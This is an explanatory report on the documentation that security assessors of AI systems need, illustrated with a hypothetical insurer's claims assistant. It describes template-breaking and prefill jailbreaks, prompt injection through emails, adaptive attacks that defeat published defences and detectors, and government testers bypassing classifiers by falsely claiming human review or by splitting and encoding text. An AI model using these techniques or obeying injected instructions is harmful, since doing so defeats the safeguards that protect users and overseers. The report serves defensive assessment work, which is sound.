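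The template also covers what happens to the model's earlier reasoning. gpt-oss writes its reasoning and its final answer in separate channels. OpenAI tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still calling tools. If a test copy drops it too early, the assistant would decide whether to pay a claim without its earlier reasoning about why it looked the claim up. OpenAI also says that it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer. An assessor who finds harmful text should therefore report which channel it came from and whether users can see that channel.

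A company that rents gpt-oss usually doesn't handle harmony itself, because the host converts its messages. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrong conversion will at least make tool calls less reliable. It provides a test in which a good host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k (at least one of k attempts works) and pass^k (all k work). OpenAI calls this a smoke test, meaning a quick check for major faults. The test can show that the assistant can request a payment, but not whether it resists a fraudulent request.

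### What happens when an attacker breaks the template

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined how templates affect a model's refusals. A model learns to refuse harmful requests in conversations that follow its template, but an attacker does not have to follow it. The researchers sent eight models 520 harmful instructions from a public test set, first normally and then with the template changed in two ways. One attack removed the special markers. The other wrote the opening words of a compliant answer in the space reserved for the model's reply, so that the model would continue them.

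A second language model judged whether each response was harmful. These are the percentages of requests that produced a harmful response:

| Model | Normal request | Markers removed | Reply already started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 40.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral | 22.9 | 55.6 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 51.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1 | – | 83.5 |
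| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | – | 8.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | – | 24.2 |

The gaps appear because users could not remove the markers through the Gemini and Claude interfaces. Openings written for each request worked better against the Claude models, succeeding 80.0% of the time against Claude 2.1 and 48.1% of the time against Claude 3 Opus.

The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. Jiang and colleagues also scored responses by counting every one without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. By that measure, removing the markers succeeded 90.6% of the time against Vicuna, more than twice the judge's figure.

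An assessor can create the same conditions by accident. A test copy that omits the markers could make Llama 3 appear to comply with half of all harmful requests when the deployed version complies with none. Using another model's template can make the measured compliance rate too high or too low. When the researchers used a template from OpenAI, the rate rose from 3.7% to 37.9% for Vicuna but fell from 22.9% to 9.0% for Mistral.

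Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on examples of both attacks, which cut the success rate of the started-reply attack from 89.4% to 1.9% but also lowered the model's general helpfulness score from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered that attack's success rate only to 63.3%.

All eight models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But developers still test for related weaknesses. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to prefill, text that someone else puts at the start of the model's reply.

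The risk to the insurer depends on how much of the sequence a claimant controls. A claimant writes the email but does not normally write the markers or the start of the reply. But if the software converts marker text typed in an email into real markers, the claimant could end the user message and start another with a higher rank. The assessor can check this by sending an email containing marker text and inspecting the tokens that reach the model. The documentation should therefore include the template and explain how the software treats such text.

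### How much a system prompt changes the results

To measure the effect of a deployed prompt, a tester runs the same model with and without it. Anthropic (2026) publishes results of this kind in its Transparency Hub. It tests models through its developer interface with no added instructions, then on claude.ai, its chat product, where the company's system prompt applies. Higher percentages are better:

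| Measure | Model | No added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats opposing political requests alike | Sonnet 5 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Treats opposing political requests alike | Sonnet 5.5 | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Acknowledges other political views | Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Responds appropriately throughout a long conversation about elections | Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Responds appropriately throughout a long conversation about elections | Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

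The election conversations are the closest to a security test, because a simulated user tries over several messages to make the model break Anthropic's rules. Haiku 4.5 did six points worse with the deployed prompt, so a test without it would have made the product look safer than it was. An assessor would need the number of conversations to judge whether chance could explain that difference. For Haiku 5.5, the prompt made almost no difference.

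The other measures concern political fairness, not how well the models resist attacks. The largest change was in acknowledging other views, which the claude.ai prompt specifically includes as an instruction.

Researchers have also measured attacks directly, but with prompts written for their experiments. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested email assistants that decide whether to follow the links in a message. He gave 11 models 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under 10 system prompts. The temperature was zero throughout. Averaged over the models, the six main prompts gave these results:

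| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Puts security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Gives context about trust | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal task instruction | 43% | 23% |
| Puts efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The effect was even larger for some individual models. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another.

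Adding more security wording did not always improve detection. With neutral wording throughout, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of phishing emails. A security-minded system prompt raised this to 98.5%, but also adding security wording to the request for each email lowered it to 85.7%. An assessor who adds a security warning to the test request may therefore make the assistant perform worse than it does in production.

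Litvak also developed prompts that told the models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. With the best of these, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But it caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails in which the two domains matched. An attacker can create such emails by registering one domain and using it for both the sender address and the link. An assessor who has read the prompt would know to test this case, which has few examples in a general set of phishing emails.

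The low rate of false alarms also depended on the test set, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails whose domains did not match, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them under a domain-matching prompt. His results show how much a prompt can matter, but he worked alone and used no prompts from real products, so they don't establish the usual size of the effect.

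Protective prompts also had large but uneven effects in other experiments. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), adding one reduced the average success rate of an existing attack method from 89.6% to 60.8%. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) added a safety prompt to 13 models connected to outside tools and tried 20 types of attack. Success fell by 21.5% for attacks that ran malicious code and by 21.4% for credential theft. But depending on the model, the prompt helped against only 20% to 60% of the attack types, and the paper concludes that it brought no consistent benefit. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that a warning helped most models, but by different amounts. The warning made little difference to the Claude models, which already had low attack success rates.

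Developers do not always keep the most protective system prompt. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) found that attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 92% of the time without a system prompt, 82% with one that stressed helpfulness and 51% with the model's original safety prompt. Meta had dropped the safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions, so a test that included it would have measured a version that users no longer had.

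A tester can learn more by varying the deployed prompt than by only removing it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses the same base prompt in every scenario and runs it in three versions: unchanged, with an added reminder to check that each tool call is authorised, and with added encouragement to use every tool. The insurer's assessor could do the same with the emails that contain hidden payment instructions. If the assistant still requests the payments with the reminder in place, adding that reminder to the production prompt will not fix the problem. If it requests them only when encouraged to use tools, the current wording gives some protection that a later edit could remove.

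These studies do not support a general correction factor that an assessor could apply to results obtained without the deployed prompt. The prompt's effect ranged from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale, and its direction varied. An assessor can reliably find the effect on a particular product only by testing it with its actual prompt.

### Why the assessor needs the prompt's history

A firm can change a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model or changing its name. In May 2025, users of X noticed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. VentureBeat quotes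 xAI as saying the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but said that the person who made this one had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that the person was an xAI employee. The company promised further checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* adds that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its revision history. This is the company's own account of the incident, and VentureBeat calls it "far from precise" about who was responsible and what happened technically.

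Engadget reports that in February 2025 an xAI co-founder blamed another unapproved prompt change for making Grok briefly censor sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). An assessor who had tested Grok with the April prompt would have learned little about how it behaved on 14 May.

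Ordinary, authorised changes can also make a test out of date. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. It added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt, which partly corrected this. An assessor comparing results before and after such an edit needs to know about it, or they may credit the model with the improvement. On a personal blog, jsynowiec used Anthropic's published prompts to trace such changes, and found that the prompt for Sonnet 4.6 lost its section on elections in early 2026. An assessor testing election misuse would want to know which version of the prompt was in use.

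The history also determines what counts as a failure. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a career-advice chatbot against its own system prompt, which the team running the trial had rewritten between two studies. The first prompt required at least 15 responses from the participant in each session. The second controlled the conversation much more loosely. A session that ended after 10 responses would break the first prompt's rule, and an auditor who had only that prompt could wrongly report a session of the same length in the second study as a fault. Because the participants also changed between studies, the paper does not attribute the differences in the chatbot's behaviour to the prompt alone.

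For the insurer, the history should link each version of the full prompt to the exact times it was running, and name who changed it and who approved it. If the assistant approved a payment of €1,500 last month, the assessor can then check whether the limit was €1,000 at the time. Recording only the system prompt would miss changes to tool descriptions, examples or the guard model's instructions. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security, also provides for a log of prompt changes.

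### Should the system prompt be secret?

Some operators treat their prompts as confidential. F5's *Module 7*, training material from a security vendor, compares a leaked prompt to disclosed source code, because an attacker can learn from the prompt how the model should behave and what it can do. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists system prompts among the sensitive data that an application might leak. Developers also test how well models keep prompts secret. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models did as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models or slightly better.

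OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, by contrast, says that a system prompt should be neither a secret nor a security control, and that developers should keep passwords and access keys out of it. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the product and observing its responses. If the prompt contains a password or the only limit on a user's permissions, OWASP considers that design the real problem, whether or not the prompt leaks.

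OWASP's position is not entirely consistent, however, because the same entry gives a bank's transaction limit as an example of internal rules that "should be kept confidential". The two views may be compatible: secrecy can make attacks harder, but the system has to remain secure without it.

A developer can keep the system prompt confidential and still show it to the assessor, on the developer's own machines if necessary. The assessor needs the text to test whether it stays secret. A model asked for its instructions may produce plausible but false ones, and the assessor can identify a real leak only by comparing the output with the original.

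In OWASP's view, the developer has little reason to withhold the prompt. If it contains an access key, the developer should move the key elsewhere and replace it before the test, then tell the assessor what changed. Removing paragraphs or supplying a summary would be a poor substitute for the full prompt, because Litvak's experiments show that wording can strongly affect behaviour. The assessor would also judge a leak by its consequences. If a claimant learns the insurer's approval limit, the more serious finding is that only the prompt enforces that limit.

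Other developers publish their prompts, as Anthropic does for each model in its chat products. The assessor still has to confirm that the published text matches what the product uses. A published system prompt may not include the memory, retrieved text or guard instructions, and it does not cover prompts that other companies write for the same model. If the insurer built its assistant on Claude, for example, Anthropic's published prompt would not contain the insurer's payment rules. The most direct check is to capture the complete sequence sent to the model during a test and compare it with the documentation.

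## What happens when assessors lack these details?

An assessor who lacks documentation can still run tests and write a report, but the report may be wrong or incomplete. It may overstate the component's security or describe a vulnerability that does not exist. The developer may be unable to reproduce a finding. The assessor may also spend days working out facts the developer already knew, or leave part of the component untested because nobody mentioned it.

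All five could happen to the insurer's assessor:

| Outcome | Missing detail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | The software cuts long emails | The assistant "resists" 50 hidden instructions that it never received |
| False alarm | Which payee and amount the claim file justifies | The report counts a legitimate payment as a successful attack |
| Irreproducible finding | Which model provider answered | The developer repeats the attack on the other provider and sees nothing |
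| Rediscovery | How the upload form shrinks photographs | Two days of a ten-day test go on finding out |
| Untested part | The assistant keeps notes between emails | Nobody checks whether an instruction can survive in them |

### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

False assurance is the consequence with the most evidence. Attacks that ignored image resizing made a classifier look far more robust than it was, and the benchmark Shaw audited counted attacks that never reached the assistant. Researchers have also broken dozens of published defences that had passed their authors' own tests.

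The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from scoring errors in research. Shaw's corrected scoring rule removed most of the successes counted by one benchmark. Nasr and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained a program to attack StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The program had to make the model produce a chosen phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times because language models tend to echo repetition. This scored highly but revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such tricks. An assessor can do the same only if they know what would count as real harm in the product. These cases show how false alarms arise, but not how often they occur in commercial assessments.

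Differences between serving configurations can make a finding impossible to reproduce. Artificial Analysis found large differences between hosts of the same open-weight model, so a developer who repeats a test on another host may get a different result. Assessors also cannot report which system they tested or what tools it could access if they never received those details. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose both, along with the test software, the methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

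Rediscovering missing details took relatively few queries in the one case with figures. Sitawarin and colleagues needed between 49 and 632 queries on average to identify common image preprocessing, while the attacks themselves often took 10,000. Other details could take much longer to recover. Casper and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work, and an auditor without those settings has to start again. Casper and colleagues do not measure how much time documentation saves.

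Casper and colleagues also explain that an assessor who sees only a system's final output cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model. Similarly, if a payment service blocks every attack, the assessor may not see what the assistant requested.

### What the argument against black-box access shows

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to have both the model's internals and contextual documentation, but they give much stronger evidence for the value of the internals than for that of the documentation.

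An assessor without access to gradients has to estimate them from many queries or attack a substitute model. Access to internals permits tests that have no black-box equivalent. The assessor can alter the model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input, or fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether this undoes its safety training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers for each of these points.

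The advantage is less clear for language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so gradients are harder to use. Nasr and colleagues compared two attacks on RPO, a defence that adds protective text to the prompt. A gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and an attack that learned from the model's responses and token probabilities succeeded 98% of the time. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend other methods. They note that one well-known gradient attack makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to optimise about 20 tokens. Access to the weights would therefore probably help more with the insurer's photo classifier than with its assistant.

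The argument for contextual documentation relies on reasoning and examples. Casper and colleagues say it helps auditors design tests, gives them clues about likely problems and lets them trace a problem to its source. If the developer shares its internal test results, for instance, the auditor can focus on what those tests left out. If the developer claims to have fixed a flaw, the auditor can compare the model before and after the fix. Casper and colleagues also cite studies that found hateful and abusive material in widely used training datasets, including material that others had overlooked.

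These benefits are plausible, but the paper does not compare security tests with and without documentation. A firm like the insurer, which rents its language model, has no weights to share and can supply only the contextual documentation, for which the paper offers weaker evidence.

### Defences that failed against informed testers

A series of studies tested published defences using detailed knowledge of their design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradients that are useless to an attacker. Gradient attacks failed against these defences, so the classifiers looked robust even though adversarial examples still existed.

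Some defences did this with a preprocessing step, g, that barely changed the image but had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real step, then calculated the gradient as though the step had done nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = g(x)

Here x is the image and f is the classifier. The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. It also requires the tester to know that g exists.

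With this and two other techniques, the researchers completely circumvented six of the seven defences, reducing the classifiers' accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%. They partially circumvented the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Informed testing did not defeat adversarial training, one of the two remaining defences, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it handles them correctly. A classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the attacks did not contradict its authors' claims.

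By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 defences they selected from recent conferences. No single method would have worked against all 13. For each defence, they read the paper for possible weaknesses, studied the source code, and developed an attack through repeated attempts. A recurring lesson was to include every part of the defence in the attack if possible, especially preprocessing.

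Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their code or adversarial examples with each defence's developers. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply to the first message. These findings were reproducible partly because source code for every defence was available publicly or on request.

The problem persisted in May 2026, when *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both text and images. It still counts adversarial training as robust in experiments, but says the method scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

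The most recent of the large studies, by Nasr and colleagues, covers 12 defences for language models. Their attacks repeat a loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write new ones. Depending on the defence, the proposed texts came from a program trained by trial and error, a search program or human contestants.

| Type of defence | Example | Result of the fitted attack |
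|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% success, compared with 2% in its authors' tests |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% success |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | At least 90% success with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% success with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% success with Llama 3.3 70B |

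For the detectors, the search program also received the detector's confidence score and its decision on each attempt. An outsider would not usually see either, and the study does not report how much they helped.

### How much of this came from knowing the design?

Each defence's designers knew how it worked, but their tests missed its weaknesses, so knowing the design was not enough. The later testers also brought experience, better methods and more persistence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the earlier evaluations failed because of poor method, since the necessary attack tools already existed.

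| Study | What the testers knew | Comparison with uninformed testers |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Model and defence, but not the random draws | None |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Papers and source code | None |
| Nasr and colleagues | Varied; some attack programs received the paper's method section | One, for MELON |

MELON is meant to detect instructions hidden in the data that a model retrieves. It runs the model once with the user's request and again with a request to summarise the retrieved data. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. MELON works less well if an attacker knows about the second run and writes an instruction that applies only in the first.

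Nasr and colleagues ran their search program against MELON with and without a description of the defence. The table adds their other results for the same model:

| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark attack, with MELON | 23% |
| Search program that did not know about MELON | 76% |
| Search program that knew how MELON worked | 95% |
| Search program, no defence | 100% |

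Replacing the fixed attack with a search added 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the design added another 19. The search method was the same with and without that knowledge, so this comparison separates knowledge from skill much better than the older studies do. But it covers one defence on one model, and the researchers say results varied widely from run to run, so the split could be quite different for other defences or models.

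Another result suggests that effort matters a great deal. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded, but the search program succeeded 75% of the time. There were no defence details to give the program, so the increase must have come from the search itself. An assessor with complete documentation who ran only the standard attack would have reported a success rate of zero.

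People also succeeded without knowing the design. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and did not tell participants which defences might be in place. They report that participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Some of the published success rates for individual challenges are 0.0%, but these are shares of all submissions, so rounding might have hidden a handful of successes.

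The contestants had an advantage over ordinary outsiders because they could watch the model's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A claimant emailing the insurer would see only the reply. The contest therefore shows that skilled people don't need a description of the defence, but it doesn't show whether they need information about how the system responds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared with government testers

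On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with two government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They describe what real testers received and what they then found:

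| Company and testers | What the company provided | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CAISI | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand its architecture | Two new vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, UK AISI | Prototype safeguards, internal policy guidance, the reasoning of its safety monitors, models with some guardrails removed, and the option to switch off individual safeguards | Enough flaws for more than a dozen detailed reports, including faulty product settings |
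| Anthropic, both institutes | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, detailed content policies, classifier scores, and models with and without safeguards | Several ways around its classifiers |

ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and use websites its user has logged in to. CAISI initially thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other security measures. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

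UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, which helped them find weaknesses more efficiently. Testing the complete product also exposed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

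Anthropic's testers found that they could completely bypass its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. In another attack, they split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces in a way tailored to Anthropic's defences. A third attack encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection methods missed them, which led the company to redesign the safeguard's architecture.

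According to Anthropic, the documentation helped the teams choose valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". This is the most direct statement from a developer that documentation saved testers from rediscovering facts. But the company gives no figures, and the testers also received special models, scores and regular meetings, so the effect of the documentation can't be isolated. The attack tailored to Anthropic's defences is the finding most likely to have depended on knowledge of the design. An outsider might also have tried the false claim of human review.

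Both companies have an interest in presenting the work as a success, but the government bodies confirm parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST (2025) says the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of the evaluations. Neither statement compares the findings with those of a team that lacked the extra information.

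### The case for testing from the outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues the opposite, or at least argues for starting with black-box access. Models with the same training data, training method or architecture can behave differently, so a description of these cannot establish how a particular model behaves. Even with a thorough file on the insurer's photo classifier, assessors would still need to submit photographs to see how it behaves.

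Black-box tests also do not depend on a model's internals, so a regulator could run the same test on ten insurers' classifiers and repeat it after any insurer changed its classifier's architecture. Tailored attacks lack this advantage. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. A regulator therefore needs a common test to rank products, but tailored attacks are still necessary for an insurer that wants to find the weaknesses in its own assistant.

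Even a common test needs some documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that a black-box audit can stay the same only if the types of input and output don't change. It adds that an auditor can learn these types from a description of the architecture and of how the system's components connect. The paper also says that black-box access is not always sufficient.

Another argument for outside testing is that it is realistic. The paper compares black-box access to the way most people use ChatGPT, and a dishonest claimant has a similar view of the insurer's system. An attack that an assessor finds from that position is clearly available to an outsider, while one that relied on internal scores may not be. OpenAI likewise says that, in its own collaboration, UK AISI found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users without the same access to discover.

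The assessor can deal with this by reporting what information each attack required and repeating the attack without that information, as with the classifier's scores. If a photograph found using the scores also works through the ordinary upload form, a claimant who obtained it could use it without seeing the scores. How urgent the weakness is also depends on how hard it would be for a claimant to create such a photograph.

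Documents can also be wrong. In the 2026 evaluations that reached real companies, the prompts given to Anthropic's models wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. An assessor who trusted that statement would have had no reason to check the connection. A list of eight interfaces may also discourage an assessor from looking for a ninth, and a developer could deliberately direct attention towards the parts it has tested well. Testing the system briefly before reading the documents would help, because the assessor could form an independent picture of the system and compare it with the documents.

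Developers can manipulate black-box tests too. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Neither their paper nor *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* measures how often developers mislead assessors in either way.

### Can attackers work out the details themselves?

If attackers can find the missing details, an assessor who lacks them underestimates the threat. An assessment may last two weeks, while criminals could email the insurer's assistant for years. Several results suggest that attackers can find such details or succeed without them. Outsiders can identify common image preprocessing with a few hundred queries. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it, and the human contestants needed no description of the defences.

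However, monitoring can limit how much time an attacker has. Towards the end of UK AISI's main testing period, universal attacks on OpenAI's full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags during development. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that the testers could continue, and it argues that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

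This defence is incomplete because attackers can practise elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing attacks on an openly available model. Someone targeting the insurer could rent the same language model, write a plausible system prompt and experiment without the insurer seeing. They would still have to guess the payment rules and tool descriptions, and their attack might fail on the real system.

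The strength of the reply therefore depends on the detail. An attacker can easily infer standard resizing methods and practise against them. The exact threshold of a private fraud filter is much harder to find, particularly if unusual claims go to an investigator. The assessor can measure part of the difference by leaving the monitoring on for some tests and recording when it would have stopped the attacker. That requires the developer to explain what the monitoring detects and what happens after an alarm.

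An assessor without documentation can also look for signs that a test was too weak. Athalye and colleagues list several. An attack should succeed more often when larger changes are permitted, and it should always succeed when there is no limit on the change. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient attack. These checks can show that a test may give false assurance, but they do not identify the hidden preprocessing step or faulty setting that caused the problem.

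### Sharing details without giving them to attackers

NCSC advises minimising what adversaries can learn, which is a reason for caution about giving an assessor documentation, since this creates another copy that could leak. The results for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy can help. Attackers succeeded 95% of the time when they knew the design and 76% of the time when they did not, so keeping it secret reduced successful attacks but did not make the system secure.

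The cost of a leak also varies with its contents:

| Detail | What a leak would give an attacker | A suitable way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Image size, data formats, sampling settings | Little that is hard to infer | A document under a confidentiality agreement |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Rules, limits and possible targets | The same agreement, or reading on the developer's machine |
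| Filter scores and unfixed vulnerabilities | Direct help in refining an attack | A hosted test system for named people |
| Model weights | A complete copy for private practice | On-site work, or remote tests that do not reveal the weights |

Most of what an assessor needs is in the first two rows, so protecting model weights is a poor reason to withhold a system prompt or a description of the upload form.

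A confidentiality agreement is the simplest safeguard. Casper and colleagues compare it with financial auditing, where auditors are trained to handle sensitive information, work under agreed terms and face penalties for breaches. Rules against conflicts of interest also discourage auditors from misusing what they learn. They argue that such measures could reduce the risk of a leak to roughly that posed by the developer's own employees. Employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. An agreement cannot undo a leak, so it suits details whose disclosure would be harmful but not disastrous.

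Hosted access keeps the most sensitive material on the developer's servers. The assessor sends tests through a programming interface and receives the results, which may include gradients or activations. Casper and colleagues also describe a version in which assessors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, because some combinations of internal values could let an assessor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

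Hosting also lets the developer see which test emails the insurer's assessor uses, and the developer could prepare the assistant for those alone. The assessor could reduce this risk by holding back some emails until the end and sending them through the ordinary claims address.

If an interface is too restrictive, the assessor can work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries who inspect nuclear facilities on site. On-site work costs more, and would make little sense for an insurer that only needs to share a prompt and some settings. It better suits a developer that wants outsiders to examine a valuable model's weights.

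Whether developers use these options depends partly on who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which g(f) ≤ 0 means that system f meets the requirement. For the insurer, the requirement might be that no more than 1% of attacks in an agreed test succeed:

g(f) = attack success rate − 0.01

If the system is presumed compliant, the assessor has to show that the attack success rate exceeds 1%. Missing documentation makes this harder, so the insurer benefits from disclosing little. If the system is presumed non-compliant, the insurer has to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent attacks without a success. The insurer then has a reason to explain its formats, seeds and prompts, because attacks that never reached the assistant would not count towards the 299.

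## What do standards and laws require, and what do they leave out?

Most European standards and laws on AI require developers to document how a system's parts connect. Fewer cover data formats or prompts, and none of the provisions described here mentions seeds. The documentation tends to go to customers and regulators, so an independent assessor usually has to get it from one of them or negotiate for it.

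### What the European Standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Firms can choose whether to follow the standard unless a law or contract obliges them to. These provisions matter most to an assessor:

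| Provision | Who acts | Strength | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Developers | Shall | Keep an audit trail that covers the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts |
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Shall | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets, including their interdependencies and connections |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Shall | Document the system's design and maintenance plans, with an audit trail |
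| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Should | Make this documentation available to operators and data custodians |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Should | Include security-relevant information, such as training data sources, limitations, guardrails and potential failure modes |
| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | Log changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | Shall | Test the system before deployment, with support from developers |
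| 5.2.5-2.1 | Operators and developers | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |

A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and an operator deploys one in its own infrastructure. The insurer built its claims assistant and also runs it, so it is both developer and operator. The company that rents out the language model is a developer too. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity.

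The asset inventory is the nearest equivalent to an interface table. The insurer's inventory would have to show that the assistant reads claim records and calls the payment service. But the provision does not require the inventory to record who can influence the data on each connection, which checks apply, or what happens when something fails. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to grant the system only the permissions it needs and to assess the risk of those permissions. The insurer would struggle to justify letting the assistant pay out €10,000 when a person is supposed to approve anything above €1,000.

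The standard requires an audit trail that covers prompts, partly to support security auditing, but only recommends logging changes to system prompts. The insurer therefore has to keep some record of how it manages its prompts, but could arguably comply without recording every edit.

No provision covers the format of inputs and outputs. The closest is 5.1.3-1.2, which requires developers to manage the risks of functions the product does not need. ETSI's example is a model that accepts several types of input in a system that uses only one. The insurer would have to consider whether its text-only assistant can also receive images, but it would not have to document pixel ranges, character encodings or length limits.

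The standard also requires separate environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls and minimal permissions. It has no equivalent requirement to document the test environment or the outside systems that environment can reach, which was the weak point in the 2026 evaluations that reached real companies.

### Who receives the documentation

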